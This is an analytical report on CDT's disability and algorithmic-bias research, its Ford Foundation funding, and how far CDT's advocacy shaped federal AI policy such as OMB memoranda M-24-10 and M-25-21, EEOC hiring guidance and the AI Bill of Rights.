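CDT's first report of this period, *Challenging the Use of Algorithm-driven Decision-making in Benefits Determinations* (Brown, Richardson and colleagues, 2020), examined ten years of lawsuits over software that decides who gets public benefits and how much. It found that these tools frequently reduced or denied benefits, and analysed what had gone wrong and which legal arguments plaintiffs had used. Lawsuits can document individual failures in detail, but they don't cover people who never found a lawyer.

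*Ableism And Disability Discrimination In New Surveillance Technologies* (Brown, Shetty and colleagues, 2022) covers monitoring in schools, policing, health care and workplaces. It combines a review of research and law with personal accounts. One came from Courtney Bergan, who had approval for breaks during a remote law school admissions test. The proctor still refused to let Bergan use the toilet or get up to take medication. The harm was serious, but a person made that decision, so the account is better evidence about remote monitoring than about algorithms.

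The authors were concerned about workplace software that penalises people for taking breaks or working slowly. They recommended federal research on its health effects, binding workplace safety standards and clearer guidance on employers' wellness programmes. They also noted that the US government's accuracy tests of facial recognition compared results by race and gender but did not measure disability bias.

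*Building A Disability-Inclusive AI Ecosystem* (Aboulafia and Claypool, 2025) covered seven areas, from hiring and education to transport and criminal justice. It drew on earlier research and on public comments from disabled people. For hiring, Aboulafia and Claypool wanted employers to show that a tool measures an essential part of the job and to tell applicants about its use. They also wanted applicants to be able to refuse a tool that no accommodation could make accessible.

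They cited University of Washington research that found some AI tools ranked résumés lower if they listed disability-related awards. An experiment like that can compare otherwise identical résumés, which interviews can't do. However, the research used GPT-4, which is now several generations old, so the size of the effect may have changed.

### Which reports credit Ford

Only the two 2020 reports came out during the term of the Ford Foundation's grant for the Algorithmic Bias and Disability Rights Project.

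| Subject of report | Published | Main evidence | Link to Ford |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits decisions | October 2020 | Lawsuits | Published during the project grant |
| Hiring tools | December 2020 | Legal analysis, vendors' materials | Credits Ford |
| Disability in technology policy | December 2021 | 20 conversations | NetGain and Inside Philanthropy report Ford's support |
| Surveillance | May 2022 | Research, law, personal accounts | Acknowledgements name no funder |
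| Disability data | July 2024 | Review of research | Credits a Ford grant |
| Hiring tests | November 2024 | Tests and interviews with 17 people | Acknowledgements name no funder |
| AI in seven areas | March 2025 | Research, public comments | Acknowledgements name no funder |

The three reports that list no funder appeared while Ford was giving CDT general support. Ford probably helped pay for them, because part of its 2021 grant was for this work. The 2024 data report credits "a grant" from Ford but doesn't specify which of the two active at the time.

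In November 2022 the Ford Foundation also approved $500,000 for the disability and technology programme of AAPD, CDT's partner. The grant term lasted until September 2024, and the 17 participants took their tests during that period.

Some of this work began before Ford's project grant, so the grant seems to have expanded an existing line of work. Brown and colleagues thank participants in a January 2020 symposium at Georgetown Law on AI in benefits decisions. In February 2020, Givens, who was not yet CDT's president, published an article in Slate on algorithmic bias and disabled people.

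### The Borealis fund

Ford also paid for a fund to support disability groups working on technology. Its $1.12 million Social Bond grant to Borealis Philanthropy, which runs pooled funds for social justice groups, covered October 2021 to September 2024. Ford and Borealis announced the resulting $1 million Disability x Tech Fund in February 2023.

Ford approved the money for the fund in November 2021, before the CDT and AAPD report came out on December 13. Inside Philanthropy places the fund after the report, saying that Ford and Borealis set up an advisory committee of disabled people "following the report", but the published report can't have prompted the grant. Ford may have seen a draft, since it supported the work, or it may have planned the report and the fund together.

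A clearer link is that Henry Claypool, lead author of the 2021 report, advised on setting up the fund, and Lydia X. Z. Brown, who co-wrote CDT's benefits and surveillance reports, helped choose the grantees. Both details come from The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Ford Foundation Creates First-of-Its-Kind Fund to Tackle Disability Bias in Technology* (2023), which discloses that Ford funds the Chronicle.

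The first grantees included CommunicationFirst, which works to make communication technology more inclusive, and the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, which campaigns against discriminatory surveillance. CDT was not among them. The fund also paid for a fellow at Community Legal Services to study algorithms that decide who qualifies for public benefits, which were also the subject of CDT's October 2020 report.

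## CDT's influence on federal AI policy

Advocacy groups often count a policy as a success if it resembles something they asked for. Resemblance alone is weak evidence, because officials may have planned the same thing already or heard it from many other people. The case that CDT influenced a policy gets stronger with each of these that holds:

1. CDT asked for a provision before the government adopted it.
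2. The provision appears in the final policy.
3. Officials credit CDT, by name or by citing its work.
4. Officials would probably have left the provision out without CDT.
5. The provision is still in force.

The fourth, whether CDT changed the decision, matters most and is the hardest to establish because nobody can observe what officials would have decided without CDT. It helps to know who else was asking for the same thing and what officials had written before CDT asked.

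### The 2024 memorandum on government AI

In November 2023 the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) published a draft memorandum instructing federal agencies on their own use of AI, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). CDT responded on December 5 with 24 pages of comments, *Request for Comments* (2023). OMB issued the final memorandum in March 2024, so readers can compare it with the draft and CDT's comments.

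OMB issued the final version, M-24-10, as *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). OMB defined "rights-impacting" AI as AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal or similarly significant effect on someone's civil rights, equal opportunities or access to critical services. Software that scores applicants for a federal job would qualify if the score largely decided who got an interview. OMB also listed uses that agencies had to presume were rights-impacting and included a parallel category for AI that could endanger safety.

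Before using such a system, an agency had to assess its likely effects, test it in realistic conditions and get a review from someone outside the development team. For rights-impacting AI, it also had to check for unfair differences between groups, consult the people affected, tell them about adverse decisions and, where practicable, offer a human alternative. An agency that could not comply by December 1, 2024 had to stop using the system, unless it got an extension or its chief AI officer granted a waiver.

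OMB's draft already included nearly all of these safeguards. CDT praised them and asked for additions, so it could not be credited with creating the policy even if OMB had accepted every request.

CDT's clearest success concerned public housing. It told OMB that housing authorities had used federal grants to buy cameras, many with face recognition, and used them to catch tenants breaking their leases. OMB's draft list had included "tenant screening or controls". OMB explicitly named the monitoring of public housing tenants in the final list.

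That change did little about the problem CDT had described. Local housing authorities are not federal agencies, so M-24-10 did not bind them. CDT had also asked OMB to extend the safeguards to AI bought with federal grants, which would have covered those cameras. OMB refused in its published reply to commenters, *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024), because grants were outside the memorandum's scope. OMB only encouraged agencies to consider the safeguards when setting criteria for grants.

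CDT wanted a strong presumption against granting waivers, public reasons for each one, and an annual OMB report on their use. OMB did not adopt the presumption or the annual report, but it required agencies to recertify waivers every year and publish a summary of each with its justification. OMB said it made the waiver changes in response to commenters' concerns. This is unusually direct evidence that comments influenced the policy, but it does not show that CDT's comments did.

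CDT also asked that agencies compare AI with options that don't use it. Under the draft, an agency that could not quantify a benefit had to show that AI was "a good fit" for the task. The final version required it to show that AI was better suited than the alternatives. This change is close to CDT's request, but it applies only to benefits that an agency cannot quantify. OMB did not credit commenters with the change and said the draft already told agencies to use evidence to decide whether AI suited a task.

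CDT had less success with its requests on bias testing, although this is the specialty of its AI Governance Lab. It wanted agencies or their vendors to search for a "less discriminatory algorithm", one that is equally accurate but treats groups more evenly. OMB did not require this. CDT also wanted OMB to ease the legal obstacles to collecting demographic data, but OMB said this was beyond the memorandum's scope. Other commenters objected on privacy grounds to collecting more of this data, and OMB settled on measures that agencies could take with data they already had.

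| CDT's request | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Publish waivers and the reasons for them | Adopted, as summaries | Public disclosure kept |
| List surveillance of public housing tenants | Adopted | Dropped from the list |
| Compare AI with non-AI options | Partly adopted | Impact assessments kept |
| Cover AI bought with federal grants | Encouraged only | Not required |
| Search for less discriminatory algorithms | Not adopted | – |
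| List AI that interferes with union organising | Not adopted | – |
| Publish full impact assessments | Not adopted | – |

### Who else was asking

OMB received 208 submissions on the draft and named none of the commenters in its reply. CDT's *Priorities for Office of Management & Budget Memorandum* (2024) is a better guide to which groups wanted what. It is a joint list from nine organisations, with page references to each group's comments.

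Eight of the nine groups asked OMB to tighten waivers. Three of them, CDT, the Center for American Progress and the Legal Defense Fund, wanted agencies to compare AI with other options. Public housing is better evidence of CDT's influence, because the list names only CDT and the Center for American Progress for a combined request on housing, immigration and union organising. In its own comments, CDT referred OMB to other groups for details on immigration and unions but made the housing argument itself, so it probably led on housing.

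The list also includes requests that only CDT made, such as a central inventory of agencies' AI systems with alerts and an archive, legal review of AI contracts, and testing of products before purchase. OMB required none of these in M-24-10, though their adoption would have been the best evidence of CDT's own influence.

There was some overlap between the groups outside government and the people inside it. Sorelle Friedler helped write the White House's AI Bill of Rights and contributed to the Biden memorandum, according to the author note in Friedler and Selbst (2025), *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*. After leaving the White House, Friedler co-wrote comments on OMB's draft for Data & Society, a research institute (Friedler and Chen (2023), *Response to OMB's Artificial Intelligence Draft Memorandum*). Because drafters and commenters shared ideas and were sometimes the same people,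 similar wording in a group's comments and the government's policy is little evidence of who persuaded whom.

Ford earmarked money for work on disability. OMB added AI used to decide on reasonable accommodations at work and on protective actions for disabled people to the final list, but CDT had asked for neither. The joint list attributes the request for more attention to disability to the Center for American Progress and the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights.

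CDT asked OMB for examples of how data about disability or race could cause harm. It also cited its 2020 report on benefits decisions, published during Ford's project grant, as evidence for keeping OMB's existing list of uses intact. OMB kept benefits decisions on the list but removed some other uses, such as virtual reality training at work. CDT may have helped prevent the removal of benefits decisions, but nothing in OMB's reply suggests that OMB was considering it.

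### From "rights-impacting" to "high-impact"

President Trump revoked Biden's AI order in January 2025. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* notes that the revocation did not undo what agencies had already done under the order, so M-24-10 initially stayed in force. A further order directed OMB to revise the memo, and OMB issued the replacement, M-25-21, on April 3, according to Akin Gump's *OMB Issues Memorandum on Accelerating Federal Use of AI* (2025).

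OMB merged the two earlier categories into "high-impact" AI, which still covers systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on rights or safety. According to JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies*, agencies had 365 days to document their testing, monitoring and human oversight of these systems, and they must publicly disclose waivers.

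The losses were mostly in civil rights. In 2023 CDT had called three of the draft's extra protections for rights-impacting AI essential: checks for disparate impact, the right to opt out, and consultation with affected groups. Only consultation survived in some form. Goodman argues in *Accelerating AI in the US Government* that the Biden administration had tried to use federal buying power to build a market for trustworthy AI, and that its successor seems to see that effort as an obstacle.

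CDT emphasised the provisions that the Trump administration's memos kept from Biden's guidance. In IAPP's *OMB memos outline government's new AI use, procurement standards*, CDT analyst Quinn Anex-Ries attributed the similarities to a growing consensus on good practice in the federal workforce. In *Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI*, the law firm Wiley also traces the risk-based approach to both the first Trump administration and Biden's. Anex-Ries's explanation is probably right, and it makes CDT look less decisive, because provisions that two opposed administrations both wanted would probably have existed without it.

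Later guidance moved further from CDT's position. In December 2025 OMB issued M-26-04, a memo on buying large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Agencies must now write contract terms requiring the models to be truthful and ideologically neutral. The memo carried out a July 2025 order against "woke AI". CDT had opposed the order, arguing that the government should not decide which version of reality a model must accept.

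### The 2022 hiring guidance

The most direct link between Ford's funding and federal policy is CDT's work on hiring tools. CDT's 2020 report on these tools, which credits Ford, called for updated guidance from the EEOC. In May 2022, the EEOC and the Justice Department each published guidance on AI and disability discrimination in hiring.

The EEOC's document addressed many of the same issues as CDT's report, including accommodations and screen-out. The EEOC also warned that a vendor's claim to have removed bias may not cover disability. One of its examples was a memory game that a blind applicant with an excellent memory could not play.

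Neither agency cited CDT. Both were applying a 1990 law, so anyone applying it to hiring software would have reached many of the same conclusions. In December 2020, the month CDT's report came out, ten senators also pressed the EEOC in a letter about AI hiring tools. The commission had started its own initiative on algorithmic fairness by October 2021. CDT may have supplied useful examples or made the issue seem more urgent, but the public record doesn't show that the guidance depended on CDT's work.

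The EEOC invited CDT's Matthew Scherer to testify at a January 2023 hearing on AI and employment discrimination. This shows that the EEOC respected CDT's expertise, but the hearing came eight months after the guidance.

The EEOC removed its document from its website in January 2025. The Justice Department withdrew 11 pieces of disability guidance that March, but its own version of the document was not among them. Employers' legal duties did not change, because they come from the Americans with Disabilities Act itself, but applicants and small employers lost a plain explanation of them.

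### The AI Bill of Rights

Officials credited CDT in the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy published in October 2022. The Blueprint set out five principles: safe and effective systems, protection from algorithmic discrimination, data privacy, notice and explanation, and human alternatives. It cited CDT's 2022 report on surveillance and disability, which Ford probably helped pay for, and listed CDT among the organisations officials had met.

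This is the best documented link between CDT's disability research and a federal policy document, but it is modest, because the same list of meetings includes Google, Microsoft and the US Chamber of Commerce. The White House had also announced its plan for an AI bill of rights in October 2021, before the CDT report existed, so the report supplied evidence for an argument that officials had already decided to make.

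The Blueprint was never binding, and the Trump White House did not keep it on its website. Its main effect came through OMB. CDT welcomed the draft memorandum in 2023 partly because OMB had turned several of the Blueprint's ideas into requirements, including impact assessments and notice to the public. CDT may therefore have influenced M-24-10 before it commented on the draft, through research and meetings that helped shape the Blueprint. That earlier influence is plausible, but much harder to trace than a change between two drafts.

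### The AI Action Plan and state laws

When the White House asked for ideas for its AI Action Plan in early 2025, it received more than 10,000 responses, including one from CDT. The plan, published that July, supported research on evaluating AI, as well as open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. CDT had long favoured open models, but so had the companies that release them. The administration also told the government's standards agency to remove references to misinformation and to diversity, equity and inclusion from its guide to AI risks, a change that went against CDT's work on discrimination.

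In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill with a provision that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. CDT opposed the provision, and on July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. But 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors had also objected, so it is hard to argue that CDT's opposition decided the outcome.

The victory was also incomplete, because in December 2025 Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatening some states' broadband funding. CDT also opposed the order. The order cannot repeal a state law, but the threat of a lawsuit or lost funding may discourage states from passing new ones.

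### The argument that such rules slow innovation

Critics of these rules argue that paperwork keeps useful tools out of government. In a 2025 White House statement, Greg Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer, blamed agencies' slow adoption of AI largely on unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement. If a tool would shorten the wait for veterans' benefits, veterans wait longer while agencies assess it.

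Commenters raised more specific objections to the 2023 draft, according to OMB. Some thought the definitions would cover harmless uses. Others said that vendors could not fully document huge training datasets, or that doing so would expose trade secrets. Many thought agencies needed more time. OMB postponed the deadline by four months and noted that agencies could accept descriptive information from vendors when they could not get the data itself.

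CDT answered that clear instructions at the start would save agencies work later, and that the government needs people who can oversee AI vendors if it wants to innovate. It cited a Stanford study which found that three in four agencies potentially required to publish an AI inventory under an earlier order had not done so. This finding supports CDT's case for clearer instructions. It also suggests that many agencies would struggle with more demanding instructions, and most of CDT's requests would have added work.

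The critics are right that complexity can be a problem. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) found that AI guidance added to ordinary procurement rules can be hard for agencies and vendors to navigate, especially when deciding at what stage to assess risks. But the rules could be simplified without being weakened. Many commenters on OMB's draft wanted common forms that a vendor could fill in once for every agency, and CDT also wanted templates and a shared standard for impact assessments. The Trump administration kept testing, monitoring and impact assessments, so the remaining dispute is mostly about discrimination checks, opt-outs and how much agencies must publish.

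### Many groups and many funders

Credit is hard to assign when several groups make the same request. Suppose eight groups, including CDT, ask OMB for the same change, and each has an independent 20 percent chance of persuading it. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8⁸, or about 83 percent. Without CDT, the chance would be 79 percent, so CDT would add about four percentage points, compared with 20 if it were the only group asking.

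CDT could matter more or less than this, because real groups do not act independently. Officials may discount the eighth letter that makes the same point. They may also take a request seriously only because many groups agree on it. In that case, whoever organises the agreement matters a lot, and CDT may have done so, since it published the joint list and appears first on it.

Ford's connection to the result is even less direct than CDT's. When CDT submitted its comments in December 2023, its only known active Ford grant was from 2021, and it had many other donors. The comments on procurement, which fill about five of the 24 pages, draw heavily on a forthcoming CDT report. The MacArthur Foundation had specifically funded research on procurement, so it has a better claim to credit for those pages than Ford does.

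Without Ford's funding, CDT would probably have had fewer staff or published less, but it might still have sent comments to OMB. Crediting Ford's grant with a provision in M-24-10 would require evidence both that CDT could not have done the work without Ford and that OMB would not have acted without CDT, and the public record contains no evidence of either.

Ford also funds other organisations on the joint list, including Data & Society and Upturn, a group that works on technology and justice. Its support for the whole field may therefore have mattered more than its grants to CDT. If several Ford grantees together persuaded OMB to publish waivers, Ford could have contributed even if no single grantee was essential. But that argument would be about Ford's whole technology programme, and other foundations fund many of the same groups.
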